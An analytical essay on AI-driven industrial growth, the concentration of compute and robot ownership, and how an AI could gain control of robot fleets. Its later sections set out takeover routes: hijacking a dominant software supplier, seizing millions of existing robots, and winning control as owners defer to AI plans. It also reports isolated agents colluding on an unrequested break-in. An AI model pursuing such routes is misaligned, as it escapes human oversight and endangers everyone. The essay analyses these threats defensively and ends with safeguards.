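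In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, the technical version of the argument, Binder solves this equation for the 398 industries he can match to a product. He adds one industry that makes robots and one that runs data centres. In his model, a robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock, doing the work of about four people. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and supplies the computing power to replace the thinking of about 130 workers. The figure of 130 depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

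With factories running as hard as they would in a national emergency, he gets these results:

| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All output reinvested, no extra construction delays | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Construction delays and costlier mining and energy added | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Part of the output also consumed | 0.32 | 26 months |

Delays matter because a half-finished factory produces nothing. The second row assumes that materials take an average of six months to become part of a working building and one month to become part of working equipment. Materials arrive throughout construction, so a six-month average corresponds to about a year of building. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so a year is realistic for at least some large factories.

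Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly, but in his technical version it raises the doubling time from about 15 months to just over two years at today's level of factory use. That is still far faster than ordinary economic growth, but it would give rivals noticeably more time.

Growth also depends on how much output goes back into building. Reinvesting half the output instead of all of it halves the growth rate, so Binder gets a doubling time of 20 months. A commenter on the technical version asked who would buy so much, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Another replied that governments or companies might use the factories in an arms race, which has no natural limit. An AI building factories for its own purposes wouldn't need human customers either.

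### Workers, materials and chips that could hold growth back

All these results assume that machines can do every necessary job. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that "weak links" in production restrain a growth explosion. A factory with a million robots may still have to wait for one part that only people can make. Binder answers that workers who lose their other tasks can move to the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

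This works for tasks that people can learn quickly. A laid-off driver can't soon replace an engineer with decades of experience in chip manufacturing, so a small, specialized task could hold up growth much earlier. Automating those tasks would remove the problem. The economists Trammell and Korinek agree that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even without automating research. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether full automation is realistic.

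Materials are a smaller obstacle. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would barely slow the rest. Copper is among the harder cases. The ore mined today averages about 0.5% copper, down from 2% in 1900. In an economy twice the size, the next mines would work ore of about 0.37%, and at ten times the size, mining would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne. Many manufacturers could switch to aluminium, which is abundant, though their motors and cables would need to be somewhat larger.

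Energy is a more serious constraint. Building enough factories and machines for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. An economy that also stopped burning coal and gas could run on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. Binder estimates that, at today's costs, its doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

Chips could also run short, because new chip factories take a long time to build. One commenter expected this to be the main obstacle to yearly doubling. Binder doubted that it would be, because chip factories are a small part of the total and investors could build more to make up for the delay. He conceded that his model might miss the problem because it groups chipmaking into a larger industry. The objection matters more for a single AI project, which would need the same chips to run its AI and to control its robots.

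### Starting from today's economy

The yearly doubling describes an economy that already has the ideal mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machine tools. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models the transition, starting with the American economy at the moment AI and robots become able to do everything. He keeps consumption at today's level so that nobody gets poorer. He uses energy production to measure the economy's overall size, because every industry needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital to build.

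| Energy production | Factories used as they are now | Emergency use |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's level | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These figures leave out construction delays. If building takes half a year and the economy invests half its output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even with emergency use, and the second takes another 2.3. Scrapping shops and offices for their parts would save at most a few months.

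The number of robots would grow much faster at first, because existing factories could make them. In the model, with emergency use and no construction delays, it passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Epoch AI separately judged that companies could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand rose suddenly. Once there are tens of millions of robots, energy and metals limit growth more than the number of robots does.

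In the model, an imaginary planner directs the whole American economy, a big advantage over any single project. Binder also considers a simpler case in which investors put a share of national output into a separate robot economy every year. The robot economy matches the size of the existing one in about five years if they invest 13%, and in about twelve if they invest 0.1%, or about $29 billion a year at 2024 levels. So a robot economy could start small and still become enormous, but it would need a steady supply of goods from outside for years.

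### Could growth become much faster?

Better technology would shorten the doubling time. Forethought reasons that if robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles. In the economy as a whole, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production. If robots followed the same pattern, starting from a doubling time of one year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the three after that nine months. Nine doublings, or about a 500-fold increase, would then take five and a quarter years instead of nine. If costs halved after every doubling, the same increase would take about two years.

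A robot economy could also grow faster without new inventions. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months for an economy that uses existing or older methods more suited to robots. It could do without offices and canteens, and it could build cheap machines that wear out quickly, because a machine designed to last thirty years makes little sense when the economy doubles every year. With cheap robot labour, returning to some methods from 1947 might also speed up growth, because manufacturers have since replaced workers with expensive machinery and now need more capital for the same output.

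But faster growth makes construction delays more costly. If machines can produce a times their own value in a year and take L years to put into service, the growth rate satisfies:

g = a × e^(−gL)

Robots that doubled every month would have a growth rate of about 8.3 a year. If new machines started work immediately, machines would have to produce 8.3 times their own value each year. With a three-month delay, the economy would double three times before each new machine started work, so machines would have to produce eight times as much, or about 67 times their own value each year. Binder's emergency growth rate of 0.79 corresponds to machines producing less than their own value each year. Monthly doubling would require both much more productive machines and construction times of weeks or less.

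Very small machines might meet both conditions, because small things are generally faster to make. A commenter on *Part 3* estimated that a self-reproducing machine shop at one-fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks, though some processes, such as heating, don't speed up in this way. Davidson and Hadshar's third stage goes much further, to atomic-scale machines, the technology that Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario relies on. Davidson and Hadshar treat doubling times of days or weeks as the likely limit on how fast replication could ultimately become, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

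Rats are an imperfect comparison, though, because they don't make chips or power stations and they find their food ready-made. Forethought cross-checks the limit by extending the cost trend until robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, which would be enough for 100 trillion humanoids, a billion times as many as today. By then, the middle estimate gives a doubling time of a few hours, and the most aggressive gives less than a second. The most aggressive estimate clearly extends the trend further than the data can support.

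New technology of this kind would need experiments, and these may be hard to speed up. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates agents that make progress by testing ideas. An agent's intelligence, β, is the chance that it picks the best available idea instead of picking at random. If a fraction r of the ideas would work, a more intelligent agent finds a good one faster by this factor:

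(β₁ + (1 − β₁)r) / (β₂ + (1 − β₂)r)

The factor is 4.8 when β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.1 and one idea in ten works. It can't exceed β₁/β₂, which is 9, however rare good ideas become. In the simulation, tests of physical technology take 100 times as long as tests of digital technology. Even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time for physical technology, compared with 9.4 for digital.

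Luuk assumes that intelligence can't shorten a test, so the simulation isn't evidence for that claim. A cleverer AI might design more informative experiments, replace some of them with computer models, or run thousands in parallel. But parallel experiments would take more laboratories, and some tests, such as measuring how long a new bearing lasts, simply take time. This limit mainly affects very small machines and other inventions, so it doesn't rule out Binder's yearly doubling, which uses methods that already work.

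### How much time rivals would have

Suppose an AI starts with 10,000 general-purpose robots, somewhat more than the number of humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025. To reach 5 million, about the number of industrial robots in the world today, it needs nine doublings. If a rival grows at the same rate but starts later, the leader's advantage is as follows:

| Doubling time | Time to reach 5 million | Advantage from a three-month lead | Advantage from a nine-month lead |
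|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9 months | 8 times as many robots | 512 times |
| 4 months | 3 years | 1.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 1 year | 9 years | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 2 years | 18 years | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

If the number of robots doubles every year, a software lead of a few months produces only a small advantage in robots. If outside factories also made robots, the AI could reach 5 million in much less than nine years, as Binder's transition model shows. But it would then depend on the owners of those factories, who could stop supplying it or sell the same robots to its rivals.

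Rivals would also have a good chance of noticing the buildup. Mines, power stations and large factories show up in satellite images, and a project that bought up machine tools would drive up their price. A government that saw a rival's robot economy doubling every year could build its own, cut off supplies or attack the factories and power lines. The leader could use some of its robots for defence, but that would leave fewer to build factories. Yudkowsky's scenario avoids this problem because its machines are too small to see.

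Regulation could provide more time. Binder thinks governments could slow an industrial explosion but not stop it, because a country that refused the robots would fall behind one that accepted them. He also discussed this competitive pressure in an interview with Forethought. He calls a few years of delay a rounding error when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But a few years would matter a great deal to whether one project can dominate the others. Three years of permits and inspections would last twelve times as long as a three-month software lead, if the leader had to wait for them too.

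An AI could avoid most of these delays by taking over existing machines, but today's machines would give it fairly little of what it needs to survive without people. Most industrial robots stay in one place, do one kind of job and rely on human workers to bring parts and make repairs. An AI that hijacked them could cause a lot of damage, but it couldn't use them to run the mines and power stations needed to build replacements.

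An AI would gain much more by taking control of existing robots once people had built millions of general-purpose ones for their own use. Bank of America expects 1.2 million humanoids by 2030, and Binder's model has 20 million robots about four years after full automation. An AI that gained effective control of 20 million robots, instead of building up from 10,000, would skip eleven doublings, which would take eleven years at one doubling a year.

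## Who owns robots and computers, and who controls them

If the quickest way for an AI to get millions of robots is to take over existing ones, it matters who owns those robots and who can give them orders. Robots have a great many owners today, unlike the computers that run AI, which have few.

### Who owns the computers

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone has about a quarter, equivalent to around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. All Chinese companies together had just over 5% at the end of 2025, and their share has been falling. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch thinks the smuggling may be significant but is unlikely to involve the millions of chips needed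 to close much of the gap.

Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the five companies' share at 63% in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025.

However, the companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. The last column draws on Epoch's notes about where the developers' chips come from.

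| Developer | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | SpaceX |

The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's could be from 1 to 2.5 million. Together the five developers used about 6.1 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million, and Epoch's figures for Google imply about 20 million. The five therefore used roughly a third of the world total, and the largest of them used about a tenth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* also concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably goes elsewhere. Google and Meta, for example, use a lot of it to choose advertisements and recommend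 content.

An AI that completely controlled its developer's computers would therefore have only about a tenth of the world's computing power. To get most of the world's computing power, it would have to take over machines that belong to other companies and do other work.

Renting also means that a second company can turn the computers off. If OpenAI lost control of a model, Microsoft could still shut down the machines it rents to OpenAI. But a cloud company doesn't normally inspect what its customers run, and it would lose a lot of money by cutting off a large customer on a suspicion. Its ability to shut down the machines helps only if somebody notices the problem and tells the cloud company in time.

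Chip production is even more concentrated. Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and that Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of total computing power. A company or government that controls production has power over how fast the world's computing capacity grows. It has much less power over chips that are already running, because a chip's manufacturer doesn't usually control how the chip is used afterwards.

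### Who owns the robots

Thousands of manufacturers own the world's industrial robots, but about 43% of the robots were in China in 2024. China had 2,027,000, according to Xinhua (2025), out of a world total of 4,664,000, according to China Daily. China's share is rising, as its factories installed 354,000 robots in 2025, or 59% of all new ones, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The United States came second with almost 38,500, followed by Japan with about 36,200 and South Korea with 30,000.

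No single industry has most of the robots. In China, electronics companies installed 96,400 robots in 2025, carmakers 78,900, and metal and machinery companies 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) reports that carmakers were the largest buyers in the United States, with 13,500 out of about 38,000. Ownership is wider still outside factories, where farmers own tractors that steer themselves and households own robot vacuum cleaners.

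American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, but China has more robots than any other country. To control many of the world's robots, an AI that escaped from an American laboratory would have to get into Chinese factory networks, and China would have strong reasons to keep it out.

Few companies make humanoid robots, and nearly all of them are Chinese. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) counts about 19,100 shipments in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) cites the research company IDC's count of nearly 25,000. By IDC's count, China also accounted for about 78% of the market.

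The leading companies' shares changed a lot within the year. IT Home's *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the third-quarter figures, which are also from Counterpoint.

| Maker | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 43% | 28.8% |
| Unitree | 31% | 26.1% |
| UBTECH | 4.4% | 19.8% |
| Booster Robotics | Not in the top five | 5.3% |
| Galbot | 5% | 5.0% |
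| Leju Robotics | 2.9% | Not in the top five |

The top five makers had about 85% of the market in both periods, but the two largest makers' share fell from about three quarters to 55%. The market is growing so fast that a new product can change the ranking within months, so these shares are weak evidence of who will lead when there are millions of humanoids.

Most of these robots would be of little use to an AI trying to survive without people. Counterpoint says more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and training data collection. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, together about 4,000 robots.

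Robot software could become much more concentrated than robot ownership. Several robot makers also develop the AI that runs their machines. AgiBot has been working on a general model called GO-3, and Galbot has its own models for industrial work that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. AgiBot also rents out robots, so a customer can use one without owning the machine or its software.

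### Would new robots stay with many owners?

In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson argues that robots will mostly appear where factories and workers already are. Suppose American companies have the best AI. Their AI can design better robots, but building them takes factories, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI company would therefore earn most by selling its services abroad. Its AI might show workers in a German factory how to build robots with their existing machines, and those robots would be in Germany.

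The pattern would continue as robots built more robots. If the first million robots were spread across thirty countries, the factories they built would mostly be in those countries too.

How much the German company earned from this would depend on competition among AI sellers. A single AI company could charge a monopoly price and take most of the profit. If several companies offered similar AI, they would undercut one another, and the German company would keep more. If the American government banned the sales, customers might turn to Chinese AI.

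Governments also protect their own industries. Xinhua reports that China's current five-year plan emphasizes technological self-reliance in robotics, and that Chinese makers supplied 55% of the industrial robots installed there in 2025. The International Federation of Robotics expects trade and industrial policy to move more manufacturing back to high-wage countries. A government that pays for a domestic robot industry is unlikely to let a foreign company buy all of it.

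Davidson leaves open whether American companies could later buy up most of the world's physical capital and so own both the AI and the machines. The companies could also tell their AI not to help foreign customers copy the technology. The German factory's managers would then own robots that they could not repair or reproduce without American help.

### What reinvestment would do

Even if ownership is widely spread at first, some owners may reinvest more than others. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep rising because the rich save more and get better returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was probably wrong about the past, because capital needs labour. When there are more hammers than workers to use them, hammers are worth less and workers' labour is worth more. So as the rich accumulated capital, its returns tended to fall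 and wages tended to rise.

Robots can serve as workers as well as tools. If they could do all the work, an owner could keep adding machines without running out of workers, and a labor shortage would no longer slow the accumulation of capital.

Suppose two groups each own half of the world's machines, which earn 10% a year after the cost of wear. One group reinvests all of its earnings and the other spends half. After fifty years the first group has about ten times as much as the second. If machines double every year when all earnings are reinvested, as Binder's model suggests they might, the first group has about 18 times as much after ten years.

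In his summary of the essay he wrote with Trammell, Patel says that full automation will probably lead to ever-increasing inequality, with the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors controlling all the galaxies. In the Forethought interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, Trammell also discusses why poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones, and how private investments that ordinary savers can't buy are already concentrating wealth.

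The essay quickly drew replies. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, discusses its claims that workers' share of income will fall to zero and that a global tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. He found it hard to keep track of the separate questions, such as how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. These details make a large difference. If faster wear cut the return in the example from 10% to 5%, after fifty years the patient group would have about three times as much as the other, rather than ten times as much.

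In another reply, *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions, some of them false or absurd. Any forecast about who will own distant galaxies depends heavily on the assumption that somebody will still be enforcing the owners' property rights. If an AI took control of the robots, it would not need to buy them first, and today's investors would lose out along with everyone else.

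The argument about reinvestment supports a rise in inequality better than it supports a single winner, because a thousand patient investors could end up owning nearly everything between them. A single decision-maker would take charge only after a further step, such as one company managing all their machines.

In his 2015 article *Who Owns the Robots Rules the World*, the economist Richard Freeman argued that, to reduce inequality, workers should own part of the capital that replaces them, for example through shares in their employers. This would spread the income from robots widely but do much less to spread control, because a worker with a few shares in a robot company can't tell the robots what to do or switch them off.

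### Why decisions might move to the centre

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows what her customers like, and much of this knowledge is hard to write down or pass on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens to this argument if AI can record such knowledge and a central office can process all of it.

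They model a headquarters and several local managers, such as those of a café chain. The managers put effort into things that no contract can fully specify, like learning what the neighbourhood wants to eat. A manager who owns her café has more reason to make this effort, because she can keep some of the benefit even if she falls out with headquarters. If her knowledge can't be separated from her, it is more efficient for her to own the café. But if AI can copy what she knows, headquarters can use the knowledge without her and coordinate all the cafés.

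Let λ be the factor by which coordination raises the value of extra effort, and α the fraction of that value a manager could get without headquarters. There are N sites, and headquarters can process information from K of them. Central ownership is more efficient whenever:

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

Suppose a company has 100 warehouses and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only 20 of them, the condition holds only if coordination makes effort about six times as valuable, which is unlikely. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, a gain of just over 20% is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership might be better even with a smaller gain.

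Some companies moved decisions to headquarters long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, how much to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said that a manager's responsibility was to execute the plan, "not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research showing that single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007.

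They expect AI to lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. The retail evidence fits this, although big chains had other advantages, such as buying in bulk. Shops are also much alike, so a central plan that works for them may work less well for repairs or construction.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why some decisions would stay local. People may remain better at handling rare situations that leave little data to learn from. The law may keep requiring a human pilot or doctor. Signals also take time to travel, and a drone in combat may have to react within milliseconds. But this last reason supports local computing more than local control. A robot can carry its own computer and react without waiting for instructions from headquarters. That computer can still run a copy of the same model as every other robot, with the same goals.

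In the model, headquarters also acts in its own interest. If headquarters lets an AI make its decisions, that AI gains all the control that has moved there.

### How owners can lose control

Machines with different owners can run the same software. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because of concerns about Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and updated the software over the internet. The cars belonged to about as many people, but any flaw in Autopilot affected all of them. If one AI model ran two million robots, they might all respond to the same event in the same way, and so act together without communicating.

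A maker can also lock or change a machine after selling it. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had stolen farm equipment worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. The thieves moved the machines more than a thousand kilometres to Chechnya, then found that someone had locked them remotely. Remote locking could also be used against a machine's rightful owner.

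Disabling machines is much easier than directing them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks, but it didn't give anyone control of the computers. To make robots do useful work against their owners' wishes, an attacker would need software that could operate them in millions of different places, and would have to keep the owners from stopping them. A supplier whose AI model runs the robots already has most of that software.

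Elon Musk said on a Tesla earnings call in October 2025 that he wouldn't feel comfortable building a "robot army" unless he had a strong influence over it, though he added that this needn't be control. He was seeking a larger voting stake in Tesla at the time, and he meant influence through those votes, not through ownership of individual robots. His concern makes most sense if Tesla will keep some power over the robots after building them, either by operating them itself or through their software. Anyone who gained control of Tesla, including an AI that its managers relied on, would then gain that power too.

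Owners can also give control away voluntarily. The manager of a cookie shop could taste a batch to see whether the computer's plan had worked. But the owner of a thousand robots might get a plan that runs for months, involves hundreds of suppliers and is too complicated for anyone on the staff to evaluate. He could still reject it, though he would have no good reason to, especially if previous plans had made money and competitors were accepting similar ones. After a few years he might no longer employ anyone who could run the business without the AI. He would then lose the company if he used his legal right to refuse its plans.

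The governments in AI 2027 lose control by following an AI's advice. Losing control this way may be the hardest of these problems to notice, because an owner who follows the advice sees a business that is doing well. By contrast, a stolen password leaves traces, and a bad update makes machines fail.

Finally, an attacker can gain access to a machine without permission. When more machines run the same software, a single flaw exposes more of them, and an attacker has more to gain by finding it. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated found one another and worked together on a break-in that nobody had asked for.

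That attack took place on computers, where agents can exchange messages almost instantly. Running a robot economy would require agents to cooperate for years on many kinds of work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies from 2025 in which teams of language-model agents often failed to beat a single agent and sometimes did worse. More recent systems may cooperate better, but many copies of a system won't necessarily form an effective organization.

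### A million owners and three suppliers

Imagine ten million robots with a million owners, who have ten robots each on average. Three companies supply all the software, with shares of 60%, 25% and 15%. The number of controllers depends on which kind of control one counts:

| Power over the robots | Who has it | Number of controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning work, charging batteries, blocking a doorway | Owners | 1,000,000 |
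| Changing what the robots do through an update | Software suppliers | 3 |
| Training the underlying AI model, if all three suppliers license the same one | AI developer | 1 |

Ownership in this industry is extremely dispersed by the usual measure, but the largest supplier can change the behaviour of six million robots with one update. An AI that took over that supplier would not have to deal with the owners one at a time. Having two other suppliers protects the remaining four million robots only if the suppliers' software is really different. If all three adapted the same developer's model, a hidden flaw in it could affect all ten million robots.

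Another measure of concentration is the chance that two robots picked at random have the same supplier. In the example, this is about 45%. If each humanoid maker wrote its own software, it would have been about 29% for the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 and 20% for those shipped in the third quarter. The humanoid market was therefore less concentrated than the example, and its concentration was falling. However, nearly all the makers were in China, so a single government might be able to give orders to most of them.

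The owners in the example still have some power, because they know where their robots are and the robots need electricity and repairs. But a million people acting separately would respond unevenly, and many wouldn't know anything was wrong until the robots in other places had also begun to act.

### What would help owners keep control

Using several suppliers limits the damage any one of them can do, but it also matters how owners divide their purchases. Suppose a million owners have ten robots each. If 600,000 of them bought only from the largest supplier and the rest bought only from the others, a hostile update from the largest supplier would leave the first group with no robots they could trust. If every owner bought six robots from the largest supplier and four from the others, the update would still affect six million robots, but every owner would have four left for essential work.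 Mixed fleets cost more to run because staff need two sets of parts and training, so owners may not choose them without outside pressure.

Robots that work without an internet connection are harder to take over remotely, and they keep working if the supplier goes bankrupt. In late 2024 the maker of Moxie, a robot companion for children, ran out of money and warned families that their robots would stop working because they depended on its online service. But a robot that never connects can't receive security fixes or learn from other robots' experience. A compromise is to let owners test each update on a few machines before installing it on the rest. This would catch an update that fails immediately, as CrowdStrike's did, but not one that behaves normally until a particular date. And if the model already installed on a robot has the wrong goals, disconnecting the robot doesn't correct them.

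A physical switch that cuts a robot's power is one of the most reliable protections because it doesn't depend on the robot's software. It works best when a person is nearby and notices the problem. If people switched off 99% of the six million robots in the example, 60,000 would remain active, roughly as many humanoids as TechNode expects makers to ship in 2026. That many would be dangerous in a city, but humanoids run for only a few hours on a battery, and 60,000 of them could not hold the world's power stations and mines against everyone else. The danger is greater where few people remain, such as in a fully automated factory, or where switching off the robots would also shut down a hospital or a water supply.

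Owners and governments could use their own AI to look for flaws, inspect updates and watch for robots that behave strangely. Defenders have an advantage because they can examine their own systems openly and at length, while an attacker has to avoid being noticed. But they also need to fix flaws faster than attackers find them, which is difficult for a factory that can't stop its machines every week to install fixes. If the defenders' AI is several months behind the attacker's, it may fail to recognize some attacks.

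Defenders would also depend on developers for their AI. A robot owner who bought both the robots' software and the monitoring system from the largest supplier would be relying on one company's AI to monitor itself. Buying the monitoring system from another developer is better, and it is still possible today, when at least five developers have large amounts of computing power. If one project pulled far ahead of the others, owners would have to choose between a weaker monitoring system and one made by the project they were worried about.
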